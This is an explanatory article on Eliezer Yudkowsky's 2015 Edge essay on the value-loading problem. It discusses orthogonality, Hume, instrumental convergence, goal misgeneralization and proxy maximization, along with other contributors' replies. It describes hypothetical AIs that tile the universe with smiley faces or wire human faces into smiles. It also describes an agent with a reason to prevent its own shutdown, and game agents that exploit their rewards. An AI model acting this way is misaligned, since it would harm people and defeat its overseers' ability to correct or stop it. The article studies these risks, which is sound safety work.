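# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 Edge essay "The Value-Loading Problem"

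## The essay, the question it answered and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) is an essay of about a thousand words on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Yudkowsky claims that the most important problem in the field is how to build a machine that is far smarter than people and wants good outcomes, and that nobody had proposed a full solution, even in principle. He wrote the essay for Edge.org, a website that the literary agent John Brockman ran as a kind of online salon.

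Every January, Brockman asked the salon's members one question, a custom that began in 1998 according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015). For 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think. In his introduction, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he mentioned Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race, and asked whether AIs would expect civil rights and what government they would choose for people. He got 186 answers, totaling about 131,500 words, from physicists, novelists, artists and psychologists as well as people who build AI. Yudkowsky's answer was longer than the average of about 700 words. Later in 2015 the answers came out as a 541-page book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

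Yudkowsky signed his answer as a research fellow and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan describes him as a "stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" who never attended college.

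### Agents, utility functions and Bostrom's term

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* uses the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

An agent is anything that picks its actions for the sake of what they will bring about. Yudkowsky describes one as having two parts. Its utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Its world-model is its set of beliefs about how things are and what each action would cause; he also calls this a probability distribution, because beliefs come in degrees. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* puts the parts together in one line, using an enchanted broom as the agent:

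$$\text{choose } a \in A \text{ so that } \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,] \text{ is high}$$

Here *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *U* is the utility function, and the expression in the middle is the average score the agent expects from action *a*, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The formula requires only a high score, not the highest, because no real agent has time to check every action. Suppose *U* counts paperclips. An action with an even chance of yielding ten clips or none has an expected score of five, so it beats an action that yields four for certain. A better world-model makes the agent better at getting clips but doesn't change what *U* counts. Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its utility function scores that thing highly, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

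Yudkowsky took the name of his problem from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes Bostrom's question as how to cause an AI to pursue the goals you choose for it. Bostrom reaches this question by arguing that restricting what an AI can do is a short-term measure, so designers will at some point have to select its motives. The timing is difficult because a weak system may be unable to represent any human value, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. Writing the values in by hand also looks hard, because a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness will find no such term in any programming language and must define it in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses.

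Yudkowsky uses "the value-loading problem" to cover two separate tasks, choosing good goals for an AI and getting the AI to pursue them. In his version, the goal is superintelligences that want outcomes "beneficial for intelligent life over the long run", which is close to how Bostrom (2014) described the challenge in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* in December 2014. The term's ambiguity bothered members of the reading group in early 2015. One asked whether it covered working out what people want, writing that down formally, or making it the AI's actual motive. Another replied that only the last was value loading.

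Bostrom and Yudkowsky each drew on the other's ideas. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, reviewed Bostrom's book in an article with the same main title, *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015). He was struck by the "remarkable similarity" between the book's arguments and those that Yudkowsky had been making for some fifteen years on mailing lists and blogs. He credited Bostrom with rigour and many detailed ideas, but thought that Yudkowsky had put forward every one of the big ideas earlier. Because the two men had been sharing arguments for years, the agreement between Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essay is weak evidence for either.

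### The essay in order

Yudkowsky begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky says, anyone who thinks about AI should think about superintelligence, and particularly about what a superintelligence would want. He adds that he is not predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon.

He then asks why the machine could not work out good goals for itself. He answers with what he calls Hume's Law, after David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. An AI could have a perfect picture of the world and still prefer a universe of paperclips to one full of happy, varied minds. Yudkowsky says he does not want to keep machines as slaves forever. But if people want a civilization of happy, varied minds, they may need to give the first sufficiently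 advanced AI a utility function that is highest for that future.

He then explains why this is hard. Programmers get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted. For example, an AI that learned its values from pictures of smiling people might behave well while it is weak, then tile the universe with microscopic smiley faces once it can. People may also have to get the design right on the first try. He argues that it makes little difference whether nice or bad people build advanced AI first if even the nice ones don't know how to make it nice.

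Yudkowsky wants research to begin at once, and mentions the priorities that the Future of Life Institute, the physicist Max Tegmark's organisation, had just set out. But the AI of 2015 was too weak to show most of the difficulties he foresaw, so researchers had no way to test a proposed solution. He concludes that if the problem remains unsolved over the coming decades, he can't promise that advanced AI will be a good thing.

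The book text differs slightly from the web text, as shown by the long quotation on the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's blog (2015). The book adds a hyphen to the title. The story about Sutton is "apocryphal" on the web, while in the book Sutton "reportedly" gave the reply. The problem is "extremely unsolved" on the web and just "unsolved" in the book. A slightly more important change is in Yudkowsky's sentence about an agent getting what it wants. The book changes "extremely cognitively powerful agent" to "cognitively powerful agent", which extends the prediction to weaker machines. Nothing else in the argument suggests that he meant to widen it.

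### Where the value is

Sutton's rule is about where to direct attention. Yudkowsky applies it to AI on the premise that more powerful minds have larger effects on the world, and concludes that superintelligence is "where the utilons are". A utilon is a make-believe unit of utility.

Several of Brockman's other contributors disagreed with parts of this, but they were not responding to Yudkowsky. Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, recalls that contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting.

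Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, doubted that intelligence brings power so reliably. Rob Bensinger's digest for MIRI, *What to think about machines that think* (2015), excerpts his answer. Norvig thought people were treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower", when the smartest person is often not the most successful. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. Tegmark, in a passage that Häggström quotes, argues the opposite, noting that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

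Norvig's evidence comes from differences among people, while Tegmark's comes from a difference between species. How relevant each is depends on which kind of difference the gap between humans and a superintelligence would resemble. Bostrom expects something like the gap between humans and mice, which is much larger than the gap between a village idiot and Einstein. Goertzel agrees with him on this, though he rejects much else in Bostrom's book. If they are right, Norvig's hour of thought is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's premise, because a superintelligence could fail to settle the Middle East and still have far more influence over the future than anyone else.

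Yudkowsky's argument also requires that mistakes in a machine's values do more harm as the machine becomes more powerful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who shared Yudkowsky's concern, was more guarded about this. He wrote in his own Edge answer that researchers did not yet understand how much the risk from small errors in a machine's values might increase as its decision-making improved.

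#### If it is decades away

Yudkowsky's disclaimer about timing means that someone can worry about superintelligence without thinking it is near. It also means that showing superintelligence is decades off, or that current algorithms are not on a clear path to general ability, does not refute the claim about where the value lies, because that claim concerns what is at stake if and when somebody builds the machine. He borrows a comparison from Russell. If a more advanced alien civilization radioed to say that it would arrive in sixty years, you would not dismiss the news just because sixty years is a long time, especially if you had children.

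The disclaimer was somewhat useful to readers in 2015. On average, AI experts in the surveys that Goertzel discusses expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*, which welcomed the debate, assumed that dangerous AI was decades away.

The alien comparison counters the view that the problem can be ignored because it is far off, but it brings in a certainty that Yudkowsky's case lacks, since the aliens have announced that they are coming and given a date. Somebody who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can agree about the aliens and remain unconvinced about AI. Bostrom has a different argument for that reader. In Goertzel's paraphrase, if there is even a 1 per cent chance that human-level AI is near, the possible outcomes are bad enough to make it a major risk. Yudkowsky does not argue from small probabilities in the essay. At most,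 he shows that distance in time is no reason to dismiss the problem. That leaves open how much work it deserved in 2015, when nobody could yet test the results.

Russell also had a reason for starting work on value loading that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In the excerpt in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the original posting of Bensinger's digest, he points out that household robots and driverless cars will have to share many human values, and will need them much sooner. Yudkowsky leaves out such machines, which matter little under Sutton's rule of focusing on where the most is at stake.

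#### One agent or many

Yudkowsky gets from superintelligence to value loading by making a prediction about a single agent: "what it wants is probably what will happen." He does not defend this prediction. Several superintelligences of similar strength but different goals might strike a bargain or struggle for a long time, and the result might be something none of them wanted.

In his own answer to Brockman, the AI researcher Joscha Bach wrote that if the change came in an instant, it would only matter who had the first such machine. He did not expect that. He thought generally intelligent machines would be fairly cheap, so every government and large corporation would have to build them or risk extinction, and the machines' motives would at first be those of the organisations using them. Kai Krause, a software designer, called the idea of one large machine overtaking everything "laughable",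 but in the passage that Bensinger excerpts he mocks the idea more than he argues against it.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if AI goes quickly from human-level to radically superhuman, because one project is then more likely to get there well ahead of the rest. According to Goertzel, Bostrom expected this step to take years, while many of the experts in the surveys expected it to take longer. The essay's argument about the stakes assumes that one project will get well ahead, which is a substantial empirical bet that the essay doesn't mention. If Bach was right, every builder would still face the value loading problem, since each would want its machine to pursue the goals the builder intended. But success with the first machine would no longer settle how the future goes.

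### Reception

The fullest surviving response to the essay is Häggström's December 2015 review of the book. Häggström called Yudkowsky one of the most important thinkers in AI futurology and cited the essay as an example of how much a contributor could say in very little space. He was a sympathetic reader, and he admitted that he had so far read only a minority of the pieces, mostly by people whose positions he already knew. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disappointed him by mocking the idea of a machine takeover as an urban legend and then changing the subject. People who met Yudkowsky's essay through the quotation on Häggström's blog saw the passages on the stakes, Hume and the smiley faces, but not the disclaimer about timing or the passage about having to succeed on the first try.

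For his digest, Bensinger selected 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, including one MIRI researcher (Yudkowsky) and three MIRI advisors. He excerpted only the passage on Hume and paperclips from Yudkowsky's essay, without comment. He used the book's title for the essay but the web version's wording. The digest is weak evidence of how the essay was received, because it came from Yudkowsky's own institute.

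Three newspapers whose selections Edge lists did not print Yudkowsky's essay. *El Mundo* in Madrid ran Bostrom, Dennett, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the psychologist Steven Pinker. *La Nación* in Buenos Aires also chose Pinker, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran nine contributors over three days. The press notices that Edge collected for the book also favour prominent contributors. One review from July 2015 singled out Pinker, Dennett, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the musician Brian Eno as stars. Yudkowsky's subject did receive some coverage, as Gizmodo quoted Bostrom at length on the need for research into, among other things, how to transfer human values to software.

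Ordinary readers left very little comment on the essay. Two forum threads about the Edge answers don't discuss it. In *What do you think of machines that think?* (2015), a MetaFilter thread from the week the answers appeared, people joked about demons and academic tenure, marvelled at a program that had taught itself Atari games, and mentioned Dennett, the biologist Robert Sapolsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Very big thinkers ponder*, on the Boing Boing forum, posters argued about jobs and whether the owners of the machines would share the proceeds. The nearest thing to a public discussion of the value-loading problem was in the reading group on Bostrom's book, where one member was "continually astounded" at how many newcomers, on hearing of the problem, proposed a fix they had thought of in five seconds.

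## Why intelligence does not supply good goals

Yudkowsky raises an objection to people choosing the goals of a machine far smarter than they are: "Can't it figure out its own goals?" His answer starts from a complaint by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morality state what is and is not the case for a while, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he asks them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer treatment on the AI Alignment Forum. You can find out that the sun is shining by looking out of the window, but to conclude that you ought to go outside, you also need something like "it's better to be warm than cold".

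Yudkowsky's essay dates Hume's observation to 1739, which is a year early, though the mistake doesn't affect the argument. The observation comes from the third book of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, which was published nearly two years after the first two, according to G. J. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

In Yudkowsky's modern version, an agent's utility function contains information that its world-model doesn't. Written out as a sum, the expected score of an action, or its expected utility, keeps the two apart:

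$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome. The world-model supplies the probabilities, and the utility function supplies the scores. Omohundro (2015), in his answer to Brockman's question, *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, traces this picture of a rational agent to work in economics by John von Neumann and others in the 1940s. He adds that finding the best action takes so much computation that real AI systems only approximate it.

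Two hypothetical agents, Gardener and Clipper, have the same beliefs and the same planning software. Each can found colonies or build factories. Gardener scores a flourishing civilization at 10, an empty universe at 0 and a universe of paperclips at −10. Clipper scores the paperclips at 10, the empty universe at 0 and the civilization at −10. The scores are invented.

| Action | Chance of civilization | Chance of paperclips | Chance of empty universe | Gardener's expected utility | Clipper's expected utility |
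|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found colonies | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 | −6 |
| Build factories | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −4 | 4 |

Gardener founds colonies and Clipper builds factories. Neither has made a factual mistake, since they agree on every probability in the table. Clipper even knows which action is more likely to lead to a civilization of happy minds, and avoids it for that reason.

More knowledge can change what Clipper and Gardener do. Suppose both learn that the colonies would probably fail in a peculiar way, leaving a 0.8 chance of paperclips and only a 0.1 chance of civilization. Clipper now founds colonies, with an expected utility of 7, and Gardener builds factories, because their expected utility of −4 is better than the colonies' −7. They have swapped actions but still want opposite things. Hume allowed reason this kind of influence. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he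 says that he may long for a fruit he believes delicious, and that the longing stops when somebody convinces him he was wrong. The new fact affects a desire he already had.

### Tracing a preference back

Yudkowsky goes further and claims that for any mind that prefers the civilization, there could be another that prefers the paperclips. Gardener founds colonies because it expects them to produce happy minds. It may value happy minds because of a line of code that a programmer wrote, or as a result of its training. Somewhere in this history, a ">" entered that ranked happy minds above paperclips. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with "<" in its place.

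Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not find its own love of paperclips foolish. A mind that is "aghast" at paperclips is judging by some standard of folly. That standard also came from somewhere, and a slightly different mind has the opposite one.

This argument works well for an agent like Clipper, whose scoring rule is a separate part that a programmer could edit. It is less convincing against someone who thinks a mind gets the preference by understanding something true. That person would say the preference traces back to an insight that the mind with "<" has missed. Yudkowsky assumes in his regress that the preference comes from somewhere other than understanding, which is the point in dispute.

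### Inference and motivation

Part of the trouble is that "Hume's Law" covers two different claims. Hume's passage on "is" and "ought" is about whether an "ought" follows logically from facts. The other claim is about what an intelligent mind will be motivated to do, and the logical claim doesn't settle it. If a philosopher found a valid proof that everyone ought to protect happy minds, Clipper could check the proof, accept it and go on making paperclips. Even if no such proof exists, it might still be a law of psychology that anything clever enough to model other minds comes to care about them.

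Yudkowsky needs Hume's other claim, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume argues for this claim, calling reason "the slave of the passions." He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, a preference at least as strange as Clipper's. In the third book he adds, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He says that anyone who thinks moral truths bind every rational mind must show that they would move all such minds, however immense their differences. Hume was writing about God and humans, but this passage suits Yudkowsky's purpose better than the one Yudkowsky used.

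Hume also suggests why people find the claim hard to believe. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Someone who has always had such desires could easily assume that they come with intelligence.

Even so, the case for Clipper doesn't depend on Hume being right about human motivation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. The thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, because a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them. Bostrom allows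 some exceptions, since a very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky also relies less on Hume in his longer treatment, where he needs only the point that a mind can work out facts without deciding what is good. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce many?" are both factual questions. An agent can act on the answers without considering what it ought to do. So Clipper doesn't disagree with people about the value of human life, and its behaviour is not evidence that morality is a matter of opinion.

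Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of orthogonality, which says that an agent that wants only paperclips is possible, from a strong form, which says that such an agent needn't be twisted or inefficient. To support the strong form, he imagines aliens who offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make a lot of them, and would remember to eat in the meantime. This is a good argument that paperclips are no harder to plan for than anything else. But the people in the example want the money for ordinary human reasons, so the example is weaker evidence about how a mind that cared only for paperclips would develop.

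### The moral realist's objection

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung sets out an argument from realism that he credits to a 2018 work by Olle Häggström, the mathematician who praised Yudkowsky's essay in 2015. If there are objective moral truths and minds can discover them, a superintelligence would know them. If strong moral internalism is also true, nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without having some motivation to do it, so a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally.

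These are respectable opinions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung grants the premises but rejects the conclusion that the machine must behave well. He gives the example of a professor of ethics who offers excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that she is sincerely making moral judgements. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting".

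The reply works against internalism if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It is weaker against a realist who claims that a mind unable to recognise moral truth would also reason worse about other things.

The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to that claim. In Dung's account, he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about the world may depend on each other. If so, an AI with broad intelligence might normally acquire moral abilities too. Dung answers that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. Clipper could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no reason to change its goal, since a change would mean fewer paperclips. People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Dung replies that the truly final goals in humans are drives such as those for food and oxygen, which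 nobody revises. That excludes nearly all of what people ordinarily call their goals. He also replies that AI systems may get their goals differently from humans, which is a better answer but depends on how engineers build the systems.

Some moral realists make a weaker claim. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. It does not claim certainty because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how a mind discovers them. A machine that did discover them might also depart from human values wherever those values were mistaken.

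### Possible and likely

*Against Coercion* is about what would probably happen, while the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who warn about AI tend to defend the modest claim that a clever AI could have bad goals, and then write as if they had shown that it probably will.

Yudkowsky uses Hume to show that powerful agents with any goals are possible in principle, and then asks separately why good goals should be hard to install. The first step establishes that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, at least in agents whose scoring rule can vary independently of their planning. It doesn't establish how often a particular training method would produce bad ones. It also implies that a kind superintelligence is possible, though Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality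 thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal you like.

In one supporting argument, Yudkowsky says that if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one of them to want paperclips. He admits that the same argument works for any property. It therefore gives little reason to expect any particular goal. Predicting an AI's goals requires knowing which of these minds engineers are likely to build.

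Evidence from animals suggests that intelligence and values are linked. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because knowledge and values evolved together in living things, which learn about whatever matters to their survival. But an organism's survival is not the same as human welfare, so an AI with values based on its own survival might still not have good ones.

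Evidence from AI suggests that intelligence does not supply good goals. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and the system learns to collect it. Dung observes that a system can learn from almost any reward, provided it doesn't come too rarely. Game-playing programs have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills under just any reward, or whether such broad ability would narrow its possible goals. It is also unclear whether the argument extends to other kinds of training.

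If goals and intelligence do constrain each other, the result might be worse for people. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a significant probability that only some goals stay stable when a powerful AI reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

### Other Edge answers on what machines will want

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares Yudkowsky's premise but draws a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, but an AI has no such history.

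Omohundro, an adviser to MIRI, also holds that goals are "completely separable" from reasoning, but he sees a danger that Pinker's argument leaves out. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on and has more money and computing power. In the example above, switching Clipper off before it acts might leave an empty universe, which would cut its expected utility from 4 to 0. Clipper therefore has a reason to prevent this, even without any desire for power or fear of death. Gardener has the same reason, since its expected utility would fall from 6 to 0. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and compares it to filing a tax return, which people do without any drive to do so.

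Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like this step, though his essay doesn't spell it out. Without it, an AI that liked paperclips might be odd but not dangerous. Pinker does consider a machine that commandeers energy at the expense of human safety, but he replies that AI progress is slow and that engineers will add safeguards, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". So his real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how safeguards will be engineered and how much time there is to do it.

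The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015) argues in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* that machines don't want anything. Living things care what happens because evolution shaped them to stay alive, he says, but a computer cares about nothing. To become a threat, it would have to make choices against its programmer's wishes, which he thinks would take something like free will. But Clipper needs neither feelings nor free will to do harm. It follows its program exactly, and the harm comes from what the program scores highly. Baumeister's argument is stronger for systems that don't pursue goals in any sense, and Dung mentions an argument that systems trained only on labelled examples may be like this.

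In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that intelligent behaviour may come from a drive to keep as many future options open as possible, which would give intelligence a goal of its own. He considers destruction "highly unintelligent" because it is hard to reverse and closes off options. But a machine could gain options by destroying a rival, so the argument depends on whose options count. Wissner-Gross seems to see the problem, because he suggests that, for safety, engineers should consider building machines to maximize humanity's freedom instead of the machines' own, which is a goal that someone has to choose.

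In his answer for Edge, Dirk Helbing proposes letting machines "evolve their own, superior ethics", because he worries that human principles of self-interest would carry crime, conflict and war into the future. He expects the machines to learn that cooperation is beneficial and that diversity helps innovation. Those are facts about means, so Clipper could learn them too and cooperate for as long as that got it more paperclips. Calling the new ethics superior also requires a standard, and Helbing's, less crime and war, is a human one. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out an AI that does its own moral reasoning, but he says people would first have to define the framework for it.

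Omohundro raises a risk that Yudkowsky leaves out. If an AI's goals can be separated so easily from its reasoning, somebody could give a beneficial AI harmful goals. Omohundro therefore wants secure infrastructure that can detect and control harmful systems, in addition to machines with human values.

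## Why a goal learned from examples can go wrong

If intelligence doesn't supply good goals, the builders have to, and one obvious way is to show the machine examples of what they want. This is inductive value learning, and Yudkowsky uses the smiley faces to show how it fails. The programmers label scenes of happy, smiling people as high-value events, and a learning algorithm works out a rule for what is valuable. The AI behaves well at first, and the programmers take this as experimental support for their method. Then the AI invents molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, and can fill the universe with tiny faces that count as smiles under its rule.

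The AI has the same rule from start to finish, and only its powers change. It doesn't come to resent anybody or break its programming. Its good early behaviour is poor evidence for the method, because an AI with the rule its programmers wanted would have behaved the same way at that stage.

### Hibbard's proposal

Yudkowsky was simplifying a real proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In his magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard rejected governing robots by written laws, because laws are ambiguous and he didn't want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so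 that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done.

Hibbard's plan went beyond rewarding smiles, since he also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness and to value measures such as health and wealth. He saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

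In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the plan and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that Yudkowsky's AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

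Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling child. He replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether the pixels differ. But the pictures don't determine whether they belong in the same category. A galaxy-sized intellect could notice every difference between the smiley face and the child and still count both as smiles.

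### Many rules fit the same examples

Yudkowsky developed this reply in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He begins with a story that may not be true and that he could never trace to a source. Army researchers took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of each, and it sorted the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

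He then counts the rules that a learner has to choose from. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each black or white, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A rule puts each image in one of two piles, so the number of possible rules is

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

The same calculation is easier to follow for an image of two pixels by two. Four pixels give 16 possible images, and there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, ways to sort them. If a teacher labels ten of the images, each of the other six could still get either label, so 64 rules fit everything the learner has seen. Each new label halves the number of remaining rules, but with full-sized images, even a billion labels would leave a vast number.

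The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines which rule it learns. Yudkowsky shows this with a list of labelled pictures and a second list that the AI encounters later. For clarity, the table adds names for the two rules.

| Picture | Label in training | "Smiling human" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
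| Frowns, cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
| A fourth smile | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | Not shown | No | No |
| Two molecular smiley faces | Not shown | No | Yes |

Both rules match every label the AI saw. People prefer the rule in the third column because of what they care about, which the pictures don't show.

The enormous count shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias will be a bad one for learning human values. The count applies just as well to recognising cats, which computers learned to do after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

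Experiments can show which goals a system is biased towards learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded small neural networks for reaching a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. A network could earn this reward by seeking crosses, red things, or only red crosses. They trained 108 of these agents, most of them on two targets in turn, then tested them in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The agents were also fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The learned goals were therefore far from a random selection of the possible ones, even though nobody had told the agents to care more about shape.

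Researchers now call the broader problem goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal result that this can happen whenever the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. One partial remedy is to train the agent to keep its worst shortfall from the best possible score small, instead of aiming for a high average score as ordinary training does. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), this method was more robust than ordinary training in simple grid worlds, though it didn't always find the ideal policy. It needs some training situations in which the two goals call for different behavior, and those are hard to supply for technologies that nobody has invented.

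### Learning the right concept of the wrong thing

*Magical Categories* ends by supposing that Hibbard was right and the AI learned exactly what people mean by a smile. The outcome is still bad, because although a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, a strong one could wire human faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies.

Here the AI has the right concept, but a smile is only a proxy for happiness, something measurable that accompanies it in familiar cases. The numbers below are invented.

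| Action | When the AI can do it | Smiles, in millions | Benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | From the start | 2 | 1 |
| Cure a painful disease | From the start | 50 | 40 |
| Wire every face into a smile | After inventing nanotechnology | 8,000 | −1,000 |

At first the AI cures the disease, which is also what its programmers would have chosen. Both columns rank the two early actions in the same order, so no test that uses only those actions could reveal a problem. Once the third action is available, the AI takes it. If $A$ is the old set of actions, $A'$ the larger new one and $U$ the number of smiles, then

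$$\max_{a \in A'} U(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} U(a)$$

Adding options can never lower the best smile score, but it can lower the benefit to people, which in this example falls from 40 to −1,000.

Learning the wrong concept and maximizing a proxy need different fixes. Adding drawings of smiley faces to the training set, labelled "no", might correct the concept, but it wouldn't stop an AI from wiring people's faces into smiles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal misspecification when designers specify the wrong target, and distinguishes this from misgeneralization, which can occur even with a perfect target. In one example of misgeneralization, designers rewarded a video game agent only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, because that had nearly always led to the coin in training.

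Hibbard eventually conceded a proxy error, accepting in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that his AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. By then his intended goal was "long-term life satisfaction", a much better proxy than smiles, but a powerful AI could still find an easy way to produce it. Hibbard continued to think the smiley-face argument was wrong, and called it moot. He had a point about Yudkowsky's example, which makes the AI look like a bad image classifier. But the flaw he admitted is close to the one Yudkowsky described at the end of his 2008 essay.

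### Complexity of value

If what people want had a short description, builders could avoid both failures by writing it down or checking whether the AI had learned it. *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, argues that no short description exists. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Increasing freedom a little may make people happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have more effective ways to produce it.

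The entry breaks the claim into three parts: human values contain many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and leaving a few out can destroy most of the value. Suppose an exact description of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might achieve nothing worthwhile if the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. Labelled examples could easily leave 50 bytes unsettled, which is how an AI learns the wrong concept, and any proxy simple enough to measure leaves out far more.

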